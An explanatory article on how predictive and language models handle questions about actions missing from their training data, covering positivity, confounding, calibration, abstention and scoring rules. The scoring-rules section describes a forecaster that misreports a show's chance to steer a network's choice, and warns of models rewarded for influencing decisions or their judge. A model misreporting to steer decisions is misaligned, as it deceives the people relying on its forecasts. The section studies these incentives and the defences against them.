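# How predictive models answer questions about actions missing from their training data, and whether they can tell when they are not competent to answer

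## What it means to ask a model about an unseen action

A predictive model is a computer model that assigns probabilities to data, such as the next word of a text, the next frame of a video or the outcome of a patient's treatment. Developers fit it to records of past events, but users often want to know about things that have not happened, such as what a drug would do for a new group of patients or how a city would respond to a tax that nobody has levied. An action is unseen if the training data contain no record of it in the circumstances in question. The model produces an answer about an unseen action just as it does for any other question, but it is difficult to tell how reliable that answer is.

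An invented hospital makes this concrete. It has treated 300 patients for one illness, with two drugs.

| | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Under 65 | cured 60 of 100 | cured 80 of 100 |
| Over 65 | cured 30 of 100 | nobody received it |

Suppose the hospital wants to predict how drug B would affect patients over 65. It has treated many patients with drug B and many patients over 65, but it has never given drug B to anyone over 65. Statisticians call the combinations of a situation and an action that have more than zero probability in a dataset its support, or coverage. Three of the table's cells are inside the support, and the fourth, drug B for patients over 65, is outside it. Any figure for that cell is an extrapolation, a prediction outside the support, which rests on the model's assumptions as well as on data.

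### How log loss trains a model

Many predictive models, including language models, learn by log loss, a penalty that grows as the model gives less probability to what actually happened. The textbook chapter *Large Language Models* uses the example "So long and thanks for", with a toy vocabulary of four words that could come next. The model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the actual next word. If that word is "all", the loss is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If it is "that", the loss is about 2.53. Training repeats this calculation for every word in an enormous body of text and gradually adjusts the model's internal numbers to lower the average loss.

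A model gets the lowest average loss when its probabilities match the true frequencies. Among the under-65s on drug B, 80 in 100 recovered. A model that gives recovery a probability of 0.8 has an average loss of 0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61, which is 0.50. A model that gives 0.95 does a little better on the 80 who recovered but far worse on the 20 who did not, so its average is 0.64. A model that gives 0.5 has an average of 0.69. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers*, call a score with this property strictly proper, meaning that only the true probability minimises the expected penalty. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, argue that next-word training pulls a language model's probabilities towards the frequencies in its training text, and that this gives trustworthy confidence when the text represents the task. Training text that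 lacks an action does not, by definition, represent the task of answering questions about it.

Log loss also gives an infinite penalty when a forecaster assigns zero probability to an outcome that then happens. For example, Dimitriadis and colleagues report that the Korean Space Weather Agency's solar flare forecasts for 2016 and 2017 have an infinite average log loss. In a language model, the last step, called softmax, turns raw scores into probabilities that are all above zero and add up to 1, whatever the input. A bizarre question therefore produces a full set of probabilities, just as an ordinary one does.

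A base model is a language model that has had only next-word training. To turn it into an assistant, developers post-train it, first with log loss on examples of instructions and good responses, and then by rewarding the kinds of responses people prefer. The reward stage does not train the model to match frequencies, so the argument about log loss does not apply to that stage.

### Three questions that sound alike

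A question about drug B could be predictive, interventional or counterfactual. A predictive question is about what usually follows. Of the hospital's 200 patients under 65, 140 recovered, so if doctors go on prescribing as they do now, the next such patient has about a 70% chance of recovery. An interventional question is about what would happen if someone imposed an action, regardless of what usually leads people to take it. The table suggests that 80% of the under-65s would recover if the hospital gave them all drug B, but that is right only if the patients who received B resembled those who received A. If doctors reserved B for fitter patients, some of those recoveries were due to fitness. A counterfactual question is about a case already observed. For example, would a man of 50 who took drug A and stayed ill have recovered on B?

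The question about the over-65s is interventional, as are most questions people ask models when making decisions.

The standard account of these distinctions comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who arranges them as three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018): seeing, doing and imagining. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among cases where x happened to occur, and P(y | do(x)) is its probability when someone intervenes to make x happen. Pearl's central claim is that information from a lower level cannot, by itself, answer a question from a higher one. Sales data from earlier price rises are not enough to predict what would happen if a shop doubled its price tomorrow, because customers may have been choosing under different market conditions then. Experiments answer interventional questions but leave counterfactual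 ones open, since nobody can rerun the same week without the drug for patients who received it. Pearl also concluded that the learning machines of 2018 could not reason about interventions at all. He wrote this before today's language models, whose training text is full of reports of experiments and explanations of causes.

A short computer program can show the difference between an intervention and a counterfactual. *Executable Counterfactuals* (Vashishtha, Dai and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on short functions that contain a hidden random number. One function draws a whole number r from 2 to 8. If the input x is above 15, it returns x + r when r is below 5, and r × x otherwise. If x is 15 or less, it returns r − x. Setting x to 20 is an intervention, and it has seven possible results, from 22 to 160. For a counterfactual, suppose the function has already run with x = 10 and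 returned −4. The hidden number must have been 6, so the same run with x = 20 would have returned 120. Answering the counterfactual requires inferring the hidden state from what happened, then changing the action, then working out the result.

Without that inference, the question becomes an interventional one. Vashishtha and colleagues argue that many earlier tests of "counterfactual reasoning" did not require it and so overstated the models' ability. In their own tests, models from 2025 such as o4-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet were 25–40% less accurate when they had to infer the hidden number than when the question gave it. Loose use of "counterfactual" is common outside language models too. *Counterfactual prediction*, a documentation page for scvi-tools, a software package that analyses gene activity in cells, warns readers that it uses the term loosely, to mean changing a model's input and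 looking at the new output.

The same distinction applies to physical models. A world model predicts the next state or video frame from the current one and a chosen action. *Counterfactual World Models* (2026) uses the example of a boat in a hidden current. Before the boat sets off, the best forecast for a given heading is an average over all the currents it might meet. After the trip, the boat's position partly reveals the current it met. The counterfactual question is where another heading would have taken the boat in that same current.

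Language models pose a further problem, because typing an action into a prompt does not impose it. Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) point out in *Conditioning Predictive Models* that a prompt conditions the model on the observation that certain words appeared, not on a fact about the world. Suppose a user types that a hospital has begun giving drug B to its older patients, and asks a base model to continue. If hospitals mostly write about their successes, the model will probably continue with a success, whatever the drug's actual effect.

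### Three ways for an action to be absent

Actions missing from the training data vary widely in how hard they are to predict. Sometimes only the specific instance is new. For example, someone might ask a language model what happens to a mug of cold tea after 70 seconds in an 800-watt microwave oven. Perhaps no document records that exact case, but many describe something close. scvi-tools has a sensible rule for such cases. If the true relationship is smooth, a prediction is trustworthy when the query lies near training points recorded under the same condition, but there is no guarantee when the query lies far from all of them.

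Sometimes an unseen action is a new combination of familiar parts. An example is asking what would happen if Iceland auctioned the right to own a car, as Singapore does. Plenty of text describes Iceland and Singapore's auctions separately, but there is no record of Iceland holding such an auction. The hospital's empty cell is another example.

Sometimes nobody has recorded anything similar to the action in question, but text can discuss actions that nobody has taken. Physicists, for example, have written about what would happen to the oceans if somebody stopped the Earth from turning. A language model may reproduce a published argument like this, and the argument may be very good, but it rests on the writer's reasoning and not on an observed outcome. People have also done many things that no one wrote down. Hubinger and colleagues compare the collection of training text to a camera pointed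 at the world, and a model has no access to what the camera could not pick up.

Researchers often use the broader term "out-of-distribution" for an input that the process behind the training data would rarely or never produce. The term can apply to all of these cases, so on its own it does little to distinguish them.

The borders are blurry in ordinary language because they depend on what one counts as a part, but artificial tasks make them exact. Gangloff and Hůla (2026), in *Knowledge transfer between simple discrete worlds*, trained a small model on Sudoku-like puzzles, each with a fixed base and two to four extra rules from a pool of 49. They tested it on new puzzles under familiar sets of rules, new sets of familiar rules, pairs of rules that had never occurred together in training, and rules that had never occurred in training. Even the unseen rules had familiar components. In one example,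 the training puzzles contain rules that tie row 1 to row 6 with an offset of 1 or 2 and rules that tie other rows with an offset of 3, while the test puzzles tie row 1 to row 6 with an offset of 3.

On new sets of familiar rules, the model solved 99% of the puzzles when given a symbolic description of the rules and 95% when given two solved examples instead. When a rule's components had never occurred together in training, the model did worse with the description than a version given no information about the rules, while the solved examples still helped somewhat.

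Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found much worse performance on a similar-sounding test. Their models learned two operations on strings of letters, shifting each letter along the alphabet and rotating the string. After training on three of the four ways to chain two operations, a model got familiar chains completely right every time and the fourth chain 0.01% of the time. Gangloff and Hůla also tested new combinations of known parts, but their result was 99%. The tasks differ, but much of the gap probably comes from variety in training, since Gangloff and Hůla used 500 sets of rules and Zhao and colleagues used three chains. Both figures come from models trained from scratch on artificial problems, so neither carries over directly to a large commercial language model.

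### Competence, confidence and uncertainty

A model is competent on a given kind of question if it is right often enough for the use at hand. Eight right answers in ten may be fine for recommending films but unacceptable for setting doses. Confidence is the probability that a model attaches to its own answer, either stated in words or read by the user from the model's internal probabilities. A model can be confident without being competent, or competent without being confident. There are two separate ways to check whether confidence is a useful sign that an answer is right.

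A model is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given at 70% confidence are right 70% of the time. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes it as the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

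Suppose a model answers ten questions about medicines with 70% confidence in each answer, and seven are right. Its calibration is perfect, but its confidence doesn't help a user pick out the three wrong answers. There are 21 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one, and a pair is a win if the right answer has the higher confidence. Here every pair is a tie, which *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) counts as half a win, so the model scores 10.5 out of 21, or 0.5. If another model gave the same ten answers with 90% confidence in each right one and 60% in each wrong one, all 21 pairs would be wins and it would score 1.

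| | Confidence in the 7 right answers | Confidence in the 3 wrong answers | Calibrated? | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 70% | 70% | yes | 0.5 |
| Model 2 | 90% | 60% | no | 1 |

Model 2 is badly calibrated, since its 90% answers are always right and its 60% answers never are, but anyone who discards the answers at 60% keeps only true ones. (The treatment of ties matters. The formula in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt* (2025) counts only outright wins, and would give Model 1 a score of 0.)

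Real models show the same split in milder form. Xie and colleagues measured both properties in Qwen3 30B, an openly available language model. On school mathematics problems, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was only 0.026, with an AUROC of 0.787. On trivia questions the gap was much larger, at 0.181, but the AUROC was better, at 0.859. A report that a model is "well calibrated" therefore doesn't establish how well its confidence distinguishes its correct answers from its errors. The report also covers only the test questions, which all had known answers, whereas an unseen action usually has no known answer to check against.

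A model can give a confidence of 50% for different reasons, and the user cannot tell which applies from the number alone. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the world, and more data would not remove it. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) gives the example of a fair coin, for which no amount of training improves on 50%. Epistemic uncertainty comes from the model's lack of knowledge. If a model gave 50% for drug B in the over-65s because it lacked records for that group, a trial could provide the data for a better estimate.

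The line between the two is less firm than these examples suggest. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) notes that even a coin toss becomes partly predictable to someone who knows the coin's full physical state, so what counts as chance depends on the model used to analyse it. *Position* (Kirchhof, Kasneci and Kasneci, 2025) shows that researchers' definitions of epistemic uncertainty contradict each other, using the example of a coin known to have either two heads or two tails. One definition measures how much the remaining explanations disagree, so the uncertainty is as high as possible. Another counts the remaining explanations, so the uncertainty is close to zero because only two are left. A third, which is the most relevant to unseen actions, measures distance from the training data and gives no fixed answer for the coin.

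A model that is not competent to answer can abstain. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) defines abstention as a response that refrains from answering directly, for instance by admitting a lack of knowledge or pointing out what the question leaves out. The definition excludes refusals on grounds of safety or policy. For example, a model should abstain if a dog owner asks how much of a drug prescribed in milligrams per kilogram to give, but does not mention the dog's weight. A model that does not abstain often hallucinates, producing a plausible and confidently stated falsehood. The paper lists six situations that call for abstention, including false premises, missing details and events too recent for the training data. The closest to an unseen action is a question with no documented, commonly agreed answer. However, the outcome of a new action can still be easy to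 work out, and abstaining would then be a mistake too. A model should be able to say which way a cup dropped from a window will fall, even if nobody has dropped that cup from that window before.

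## Why the training data do not settle the answer

None of the invented hospital's 300 records is of a patient over 65 on drug B, so fitting a model to these records does not determine the cure rate for those patients.

1. Training penalises a model only for the probabilities it gave in cases that occurred.
2. An unseen action occurred in none of those cases, so nothing the model predicts about it changes the penalty.
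3. Two models can therefore agree on every recorded case, receive exactly the same penalty, and disagree about the unseen action.
4. So a low penalty does not, by itself, show which of them is right about that action.

Philosophers of science call this underdetermination: more than one theory fits all the evidence.

Step 2 is arithmetic. The hospital's average log loss is the average of the losses in the table's four cells, weighted by the share of patients in each. Those shares are a third, a third, a third and zero. A model with the right cure rates in the three recorded cells has an average loss of 0.59, whether it predicts that drug B cures 1% of older patients or 99%. Even three million patients would not help if the doctors kept the same prescribing habits, because the empty cell's weight would still be zero. Counting some records more heavily than others would not help either. *Counterfactual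 World Models* proves both points for models trained with squared error. Training determines the best predictor only on the support (the cases with nonzero probability in the training distribution), and multiplying the errors by any positive weights leaves that predictor unchanged.

### Several answers that fit the same table

To fill the empty cell, a statistician has to assume that something about drug B is the same in both age groups. The table below shows the results of three such assumptions. The odds of a cure are the chance of a cure divided by the chance of no cure.

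| Assumed equal in both age groups | Value for under-65s | Cure rate for drug B over 65 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the cure rates | 80% − 60% = 20 points | 30% + 20 points = 50% |
| Ratio of the cure rates | 80 ÷ 60 = 1.33 | 30% × 1.33 = 40% |
| Ratio of the odds of a cure | 4 ÷ 1.5 = 2.67 | odds of 0.43 × 2.67 = 1.14, which is 53% |

All three assumptions fit every recorded cell perfectly, and statisticians routinely make them. There are others. For example, drug B halves the share of under-65s who stay ill, from 40% to 20%. If it also halved the share among older patients, from 70% to 35%, it would cure 65% of them. Assuming that the ratio is the same in both age groups therefore gives a cure rate of 40% if one counts cures and 65% if one counts failures. If drug B has a side effect that appears only in old age, the true cure rate could be lower than any of these estimates.

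Step 3 applies even to the many models that cannot vary the empty cell freely, because their prediction for that cell depends on the choice of model. A logistic regression with one term for age and one for the drug assumes equal odds ratios, so it can only predict 53%. This is its unique best fit, and the software reports it without a warning. Other formulas with the same number of terms fit the records just as well but predict 50% or 40%. A neural network also gives a single prediction, because its design and training procedure favour some patterns over others.

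### Positivity

In causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, a condition called positivity, or overlap, rules out empty cells. It requires that every kind of person in question had some chance of receiving each treatment. *Addressing Positivity Violations in Causal Effect Estimation using Gaussian Process Priors* (Zhu, Mitra and Roy, 2021) writes the condition as 0 < P(A = 1 | X) < 1, where A is 1 if a patient with characteristics X gets the treatment and 0 otherwise. If the condition fails for some group, working out the treatment's effect in that group requires further assumptions.

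There are two reasons a group may have no treated members in the data. In a structural violation of positivity, the group has no chance of getting the treatment, so collecting more data would not help. This happens when doctors never give a drug to patients of a certain age or with a certain family history. In a chance violation, which Zhu and colleagues call "practical", members of the group could have received the treatment, but nobody in the sample did. Their example is a sample in which no man between 35 and 45 happened to get treatment A.

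If the hospital has a rule against giving drug B to older patients, further records will never fill the cell; otherwise they eventually will. The table gives some evidence of a rule, because if doctors had given drug B to even 5% of older patients, the chance of finding none among 100 would be less than 1%.

Ring and Schomaker (2025) argue in *A Diagnostic to Find and Help Combat Positivity Issues* that true structural violations are extremely rare. A sensible research question presupposes that the person could receive the treatment, and even where a treatment is illegal or medically inadvisable, somebody will ignore the rule, so the probability of treatment is tiny but not zero. This matters to someone planning to collect more data, but it helps little with a fixed dataset, where, as they also say, both kinds of violation amount to the same problem of sparse data.

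They also show that positivity is hard to apply when the treatment is a dose rather than a yes-or-no choice. A finite number of patients can't cover infinitely many possible doses, so almost every exact dose is missing from the records. Any analysis has to use data from nearby doses, and the researcher must decide what counts as nearby and how many neighbours are enough. The same problem arises when the action is a steering angle, a price or a sentence.

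Analysts often respond by changing the question. The hospital could exclude patients over 65 and report the effect of drug B in younger patients only. Or it could ask about a policy that uses only recorded combinations of patient group and treatment. Ring and Schomaker give the example of a policy of 5 grams for women and 3 grams for men, which requires records of women on 5 grams and men on 3 grams but not the reverse. The data can answer these questions, but the answers don't help a doctor who is considering drug B for an 80-year-old patient.

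### When smoothness or a known mechanism fills the gap

People often predict unrecorded cases successfully, so the argument must not imply that they can't. If cure rates change gradually with age, records of drug B in patients aged 63 and 64 are a good guide to its effect on a patient aged 66. If pharmacologists know how the body breaks down drug B and how ageing affects this, they may be able to calculate its effect on a patient aged 80.

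Such assumptions give right answers when they are true, but the records that would test them are missing. Cure rates might change smoothly in every record up to 64 and then drop at 75, when the kidneys can no longer clear the drug. Zhu and colleagues make the same point about the men aged 35 to 45 who are missing from their data. A simple linear model can fill that gap from younger and older men, but only by making strong assumptions about the shape of the relationship, and it may understate how uncertain the result is.

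Evidence from other drugs helps. If fifty similar drugs had the same odds ratio in young and old patients, 53% would be a much better guess for drug B than 40%. A language model whose training text describes thousands of drugs could in principle use such evidence, which puts it in a better position than a model with only the hospital's table. But applying this evidence to drug B still requires assuming that drug B behaves like the other drugs.

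A case from radiotherapy shows how many assumptions a routine prediction can need. *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes* (Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues, 2026) discusses whether proton therapy, a newer and more precise form of radiation, reduced swallowing problems in patients with head and neck cancer. Answering this requires knowing how the same patients would have fared with the older photon therapy. The method is to fit a model to 750 earlier patients who received photons, then apply it to the 93 who received protons. In a worked example with synthetic data, 25% of the proton patients had swallowing problems after six months, while the model predicted 47% under photons. The estimated benefit is 22 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 31.

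Meijerink and colleagues list five conditions that together make this estimate valid:

- The relationship between patients' characteristics and their outcomes under photons has not changed since the earlier period.
- Doctors did not select patients for protons on the basis of anything that affects the outcome and is missing from the model.
- Each treatment means one definite thing, so that the machine or the clinician makes no difference.
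- Positivity holds.
- The model's formula is correct.

They call these conditions largely untestable, and one could fail unnoticed. If hospitals got better at planning photon doses after the earlier period, the old model would predict too many swallowing problems, and protons would look better than they are. Leaving out the cancer's spread to the lymph nodes could make protons look worse than they are. The confidence interval comes from resampling the patients, so it does not account for either error. Researchers can compare predictions with outcomes in related groups, such as the 207 patients who still received photons after protons became available. A good match would make the conditions more believable, but it would not prove that they hold for the patients who got protons.

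### Confounding

Filling every cell of the table would still not be enough to answer a question about an action's effect. The under-65s received both drugs, so positivity holds for them, and drug B cured 80% against drug A's 60%. Suppose that doctors preferred drug B for patients who looked fit, and that nobody recorded fitness:

| Patients under 65 | Drug A | Drug B |
|---|---|---|
| Fit | cured 36 of 40 | cured 72 of 80 |
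| Frail | cured 24 of 60 | cured 8 of 20 |
| All | cured 60 of 100 | cured 80 of 100 |

The bottom row is what the hospital recorded. Drug B looks better there only because more of its patients were fit. Both drugs cure 90% of fit patients and 40% of frail ones. If the hospital gave drug B to all 200 patients, the drug would cure 70% of them, not 80%.

Fitness is a confounder, a factor that influences both the choice of action and the outcome. A model trained with log loss on the hospital's records learns the figures 60% and 80%, which are answers to the predictive question but not to the interventional one. More records of the same kind would only make its estimate of 80% more precise.

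If the hospital had recorded fitness, the model could have learned the 90% and the 40%. More generally, *Counterfactual World Models* states that there is no confounding when whoever chose the recorded actions used only information that the model also has, plus some independent randomness. The randomness matters because a controller that always does the same thing in the same situation leaves no record of any alternative. The data are then useless for comparing actions, even if the model sees everything the controller saw and there is no confounding.

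### Models that mistake their own actions for evidence

A related problem arises when a model trained on other people's actions starts to act for itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with a game in which one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is opens the right box every time. A model learns from records of many such games that leave out what the expert knew. In these records, opening either box always leads to a prize.

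As long as the expert plays, the model predicts well. It gives each box a 50% chance of being the expert's choice, and once the expert has chosen, it correctly predicts a prize. When the model plays instead, it has no information about where the prize is, so it picks a box at random, say box 1. If it treats this choice like one of the expert's, it infers that the prize is in box 1 and predicts success with certainty, although the real chance is 50%. Ortega and colleagues call this error a self-delusion.

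The model makes the mistake when it applies Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a belief on evidence, to its own choice. Let θ be the prize's location and a the box opened. After the expert opens a box, the probability of each location is proportional to P(θ) × P(a | θ), where P(a | θ) is the probability that the expert would open that box if the prize were at θ. This second factor is needed because the expert's choice depended on the location. When the model chooses a box without knowing the location, the factor must be dropped, so the probability after its choice, written P(θ | do(a)), is still P(θ), or one half. In longer games, the results of the model's actions are still evidence, but its choices are not.

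Ortega and colleagues also simulated a game with five slot machines. The best machine paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%, and the expert the model had to imitate chose the best one 60% of the time. They ran the model three times treating its own past choices as evidence and three times treating them as interventions, with twenty plays per run. It got stuck on a wrong machine in two of the three evidence runs, but ended up mainly on the best machine in all three intervention runs. Six runs are only an illustration, but the reasoning behind them does not depend on this game.

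A language model's actions are the words it produces. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. Most people who write such a sentence have seen the menu, so once the guess is part of the conversation, the model treats it as evidence that cheeseburgers are available. The chatbot keeps offering them even after the customer has corrected it twice. The size of the problem depends on the rest of the context. It nearly disappears if the user has pasted in the menu, because the model then has hardly anything left to guess.

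Ortega and colleagues show that more demonstrations would not solve the problem, even if the dataset contained every possible sequence of actions and results, because the expert's hidden knowledge shaped all of them. Their solution is to let the model act during training and have an expert say, at each point the model reaches, what the expert would have done. This requires an expert who is available during training, because recordings of past demonstrations are not enough. The post-training of today's assistants includes feedback on the model's own attempts, which may supply some of the missing information, but next-word training alone does not.

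### What would have happened in a single case

Suppose the hospital now runs a trial on under-65s. It assigns each patient a drug by coin toss, so there is no confounding, and again finds that drug A cures 60% and drug B 80%. Would the man of 50 who took drug A and stayed ill have recovered on drug B?

The trial does not settle this either. Out of every 100 such patients, drug A would cure 60 and drug B would cure 80. Drug B might cure all 60 whom drug A would cure, plus 20 of the other 40. In that case, the man's chance of recovering with drug B was 50%. Or drug B might cure all 40 whom drug A would not, plus 40 of the other 60. In that case, he would certainly have recovered. No patient takes both drugs for the same episode of illness, so the trial's results would be the same in both cases, and they are consistent with any chance from 50% to 100%.

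*Counterfactual World Models* contains a general proof that this ambiguity remains even with unlimited data and a perfect model. Its simplest example uses a hidden number U, equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The first action produces the outcome U. In one world the second action also produces U, and in another it produces 1 − U. In both worlds, each action's outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so no experiment that tries one action at a time can distinguish the worlds. But if the first action produced 0.9, the second would have produced 0.9 in one world and 0.1 in the other.

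This problem also affects models that generate outcomes from random noise. Such a model can answer a counterfactual question by inferring which noise would have produced the observed outcome, keeping that noise fixed, and generating the outcome of a different action. However, one can relabel the noise separately for each action, which changes the counterfactual answer but none of the model's ordinary predictions. Training cannot favour one labelling over another, since all of them fit the data equally well.

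So an answer about a single case needs an assumption about how the hidden factor combines with the action. For many physical systems there is a natural one. In the case of the boat in a hidden current, the engine and the current both push the boat, and over a short time their pushes simply add up. The method then takes one line:

counterfactual outcome ≈ observed outcome + prediction for the other action − prediction for the action taken

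Suppose the model predicts that steering north takes the boat 10 metres north, and that steering east takes it 10 metres east. The boat steers north and ends up 10 metres north and 3 metres east. The current must have carried it the extra 3 metres, so if the boat had steered east, it would have ended up 13 metres east. The ordinary forecast for steering east, made before the trip, would still be 10 metres.

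This correction is exact if the effects of the action and the disturbance add together. If they interact, its error depends on how much the effect of changing the action varies between disturbances. The paper proves that when the two act as separate forces, the share of the disturbance's effect left unexplained shrinks with the square of the time step, so halving the step cuts it to about a quarter. It also proves that no method with the same information can improve on that rate across all such systems.

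The main conditions for the correction are these:

| Condition | Holds | Fails |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions depended only on what the model sees, plus chance | an autopilot that steers by the model's own camera | a skipper who corrects for a current the camera misses |
| Recorded actions include the one in question | random steering over the whole range | a question about sharp turns when nobody ever turned sharply |
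| The disturbance adds a force and does not scale the action | a gust of wind on a drone | a worn motor that delivers half the power requested |
| No collision or sudden limit during the step | an arm moving freely in air | a ball that hits a wall |
| The model works with suitable quantities | positions | raw pixels |

In the main experiments the actions were random over the whole permitted range, so the first two conditions held by design and the experiments tested the others. For questions about a single case, observing the actual outcome helped more than knowing the physics perfectly. On four simulated systems, including a robot hand and a ball-in-cup toy, uncorrected world models explained 38–46% of the variation in the true counterfactual outcomes. With the correction, and no retraining, they explained 86–96%. A predictor that had the true simulator but did not see what had actually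 happened explained only about 50%. In a planning test, the task was to find the command that would have reached a goal in the event that had just occurred. The corrected models succeeded in 35–69% of events, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the true simulator but no observed outcome.

The method also failed where the theory predicted it would. When a fault scaled the robot hand's commands instead of adding to them, the uncorrected model explained 41–42% of the variation, while the corrected model scored about −12%, which is worse than always guessing the average. The correction also worsened the results for a block that the robot might or might not touch, even with exact predictions from the simulator.

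Records of past actions can reveal some of these failures in advance. If outcomes are much more spread out under one action than under another, the disturbance probably interacts with the action. But equal spreads do not show that the correction is safe, because the disturbance could act as U under one action and as 1 − U under the other, and these have the same spread. The experimenters could measure the errors only because a simulator can replay the same disturbance with a different action.

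### Scoring forecasts about actions nobody takes

Economists and computer scientists have met the same problem when paying people for advice. *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* (Chen and Kash, 2011) gives the example of a television network with one free slot. The network asks an expert how likely each candidate show is to reach ten million viewers. It then airs one show and pays the expert according to how good the forecast was, but only the aired show has viewing figures to compare with the forecast.

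Chen and Kash worked out every scoring rule under which a single forecaster in this situation cannot raise their expected score by lying. Under all these rules, the expected score does not depend on the forecaster's prediction about a show that had no chance of airing, so they lose nothing by making that prediction up. Honesty can be strictly better than any lie only if the network gives every show some chance of airing.

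Log loss on recorded data works the same way, with the people who produced the data taking the network's place. If they never took an action, log loss does not score the model's forecast for it. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) distinguishes two ways a forecast can be correct. It is observationally correct if it is right about the actions that might be taken, and counterfactually correct if it is right about the ones that will not be. In the paper's example, a forecaster says that Covid cases will be high without social distancing and low with it. The government imposes distancing and cases stay low. This confirms the prediction about distancing, but the prediction of high cases without it, which persuaded the government to act, will never be tested.

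A forecaster who is free to misreport can also steer the decision, as Othman and Sandholm showed in 2010. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) retells their example, which is adapted here to television. Show X has a 50% chance of being a hit, and show Y has a 25% chance. The network will air whichever show has the higher forecast, and it scores the forecaster by log loss. If the forecaster is honest, the network airs X and the forecaster's expected loss is 0.69. If the forecaster claims that X has only a 20% chance, the network airs Y, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected loss falls to 0.56. The network ends up with the worse show and never finds out that the forecast for X was false.

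A model trained on a fixed set of old records has no such incentive, because its forecasts cannot change those records. Hudson worries about systems whose training or selection rewards accuracy after people have acted on their predictions, and about models that learn from historical data but generalise badly once they can influence events.

One solution is to choose the show at random. In a scheme Chen and Kash describe, the network airs each show with probability proportional to its forecast. With forecasts x for X and y for Y, the forecaster receives 2(x + y) − (x² + y²) if the show that airs is a hit and −(x² + y²) if it flops. When the true chances are 50% for X and 25% for Y, an honest forecaster expects 0.31. A forecaster who reports 20% for X expects only 0.22, because X still airs fairly often and the false forecast then lowers the expected payment.

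The drawback is that the network sometimes knowingly airs the worse show. This may be tolerable in television, but as Hudson points out, people often can't commit to taking a very bad action at random, even rarely. Making the probability tiny doesn't help machine learning either, because a model would then need an enormous amount of training data for the action to come up often enough to learn from.

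Hudson proposes using two or more forecasters and rewarding each one with the difference between its score and the average score of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the network towards a show that is easy to predict, because that raises everyone's score equally. Suppose the network believes the more favourable forecast for each show. If one forecaster claims 20% for show X, a rival can say 50%, get X on the air, and outscore the first by 0.22 on average. Hudson proves that in equilibrium the network picks the best action and all the forecasters are honest about that action. In a toy simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes, ordinary training that rewarded influence over the decision made models less accurate across the full set of actions. Competitive training made them more accurate and led to better decisions.

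One important limit is that the proofs assume all the forecasters know the true probabilities, which is a lot to assume about an action nobody has tried. Another is that the payments have to depend on what really happened. *Beyond Self-Resolution* (Della Penna, 2026) counts competitive scoring among the possible sources of honest advice, but warns that any such scheme weakens if advisers can influence their judge, for instance when a language model reads an adviser's report before deciding whether the advice was good.

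Competition also does little to improve forecasts about actions that are not chosen. These forecasts still do not count toward anyone's score, so forecasters are not rewarded for making them accurate, although a rival can exploit a very bad one. Hudson shows that the network can give forecasters a strict incentive to be honest about more shows by choosing at random among those it would be willing to air, so it never has to risk a show it considers hopeless. Another of Hudson's rules rewards honesty about every action without randomness, by always picking an action on which the forecasters disagree. It works only if they all know the exact truth. If their forecasts had slight errors, they would disagree about nearly every action, and the network's choice would have nothing to do with which show was best.

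## How neural networks extrapolate

A neural network gives one answer about an unseen action, even though many others fit its training data equally well. Its answer depends on its architecture (the calculations it performs and how it chains them together), its training procedure, and the features it has learned (the properties of an input that its layers detect and pass on).

Suppose two networks are trained to predict a motor's temperature from its speed, using records at speeds from 0 to 10, and both fit every record exactly. One builds its curve from straight pieces, so its predictions follow a straight line beyond the last bend. The other adds up bumps centred on the recorded speeds, so its predictions fall to zero far above 10. Their predictions at a speed of 50 are very different only because their architectures differ.

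### Confidence far from the training data

Many neural networks compute functions made of straight pieces, often because they use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. A classifier of this kind computes a score for each possible answer, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that the probability of one answer almost always gets close to 1 if the input is far enough from the training data. The proof tracks how the scores change as the input moves along a ray, meaning that all its numbers are multiplied by a larger and larger factor.

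1. At any moment, each ReLU is either on (passing its number along) or off (giving zero). As long as none of them switches, the whole network is an affine function: it multiplies the inputs by fixed weights and adds constants.
2. The network has a finite number of ReLUs, so there are finitely many on-off patterns. They divide the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions with flat sides.
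3. These regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never come back to it. The path would run out of new regions if it kept leaving them, so it must eventually enter one and stay there.
4. In that last region, every score changes along a straight line. The score with the greatest slope pulls ahead of the others, and its lead grows without limit.
5. Softmax depends only on the gaps between scores. With two possible answers, the confidence in the leading one is 1 / (1 + e^(−gap)), which approaches 1 as the gap grows.

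For example, suppose the two scores in the last region are x and 0.5x. At x = 2 they are 2 and 1, and softmax gives the leading answer a probability of 73%. At x = 20 they are 20 and 10, and the probability rises to over 99.99%, even though there is no more evidence for that answer than at x = 2.

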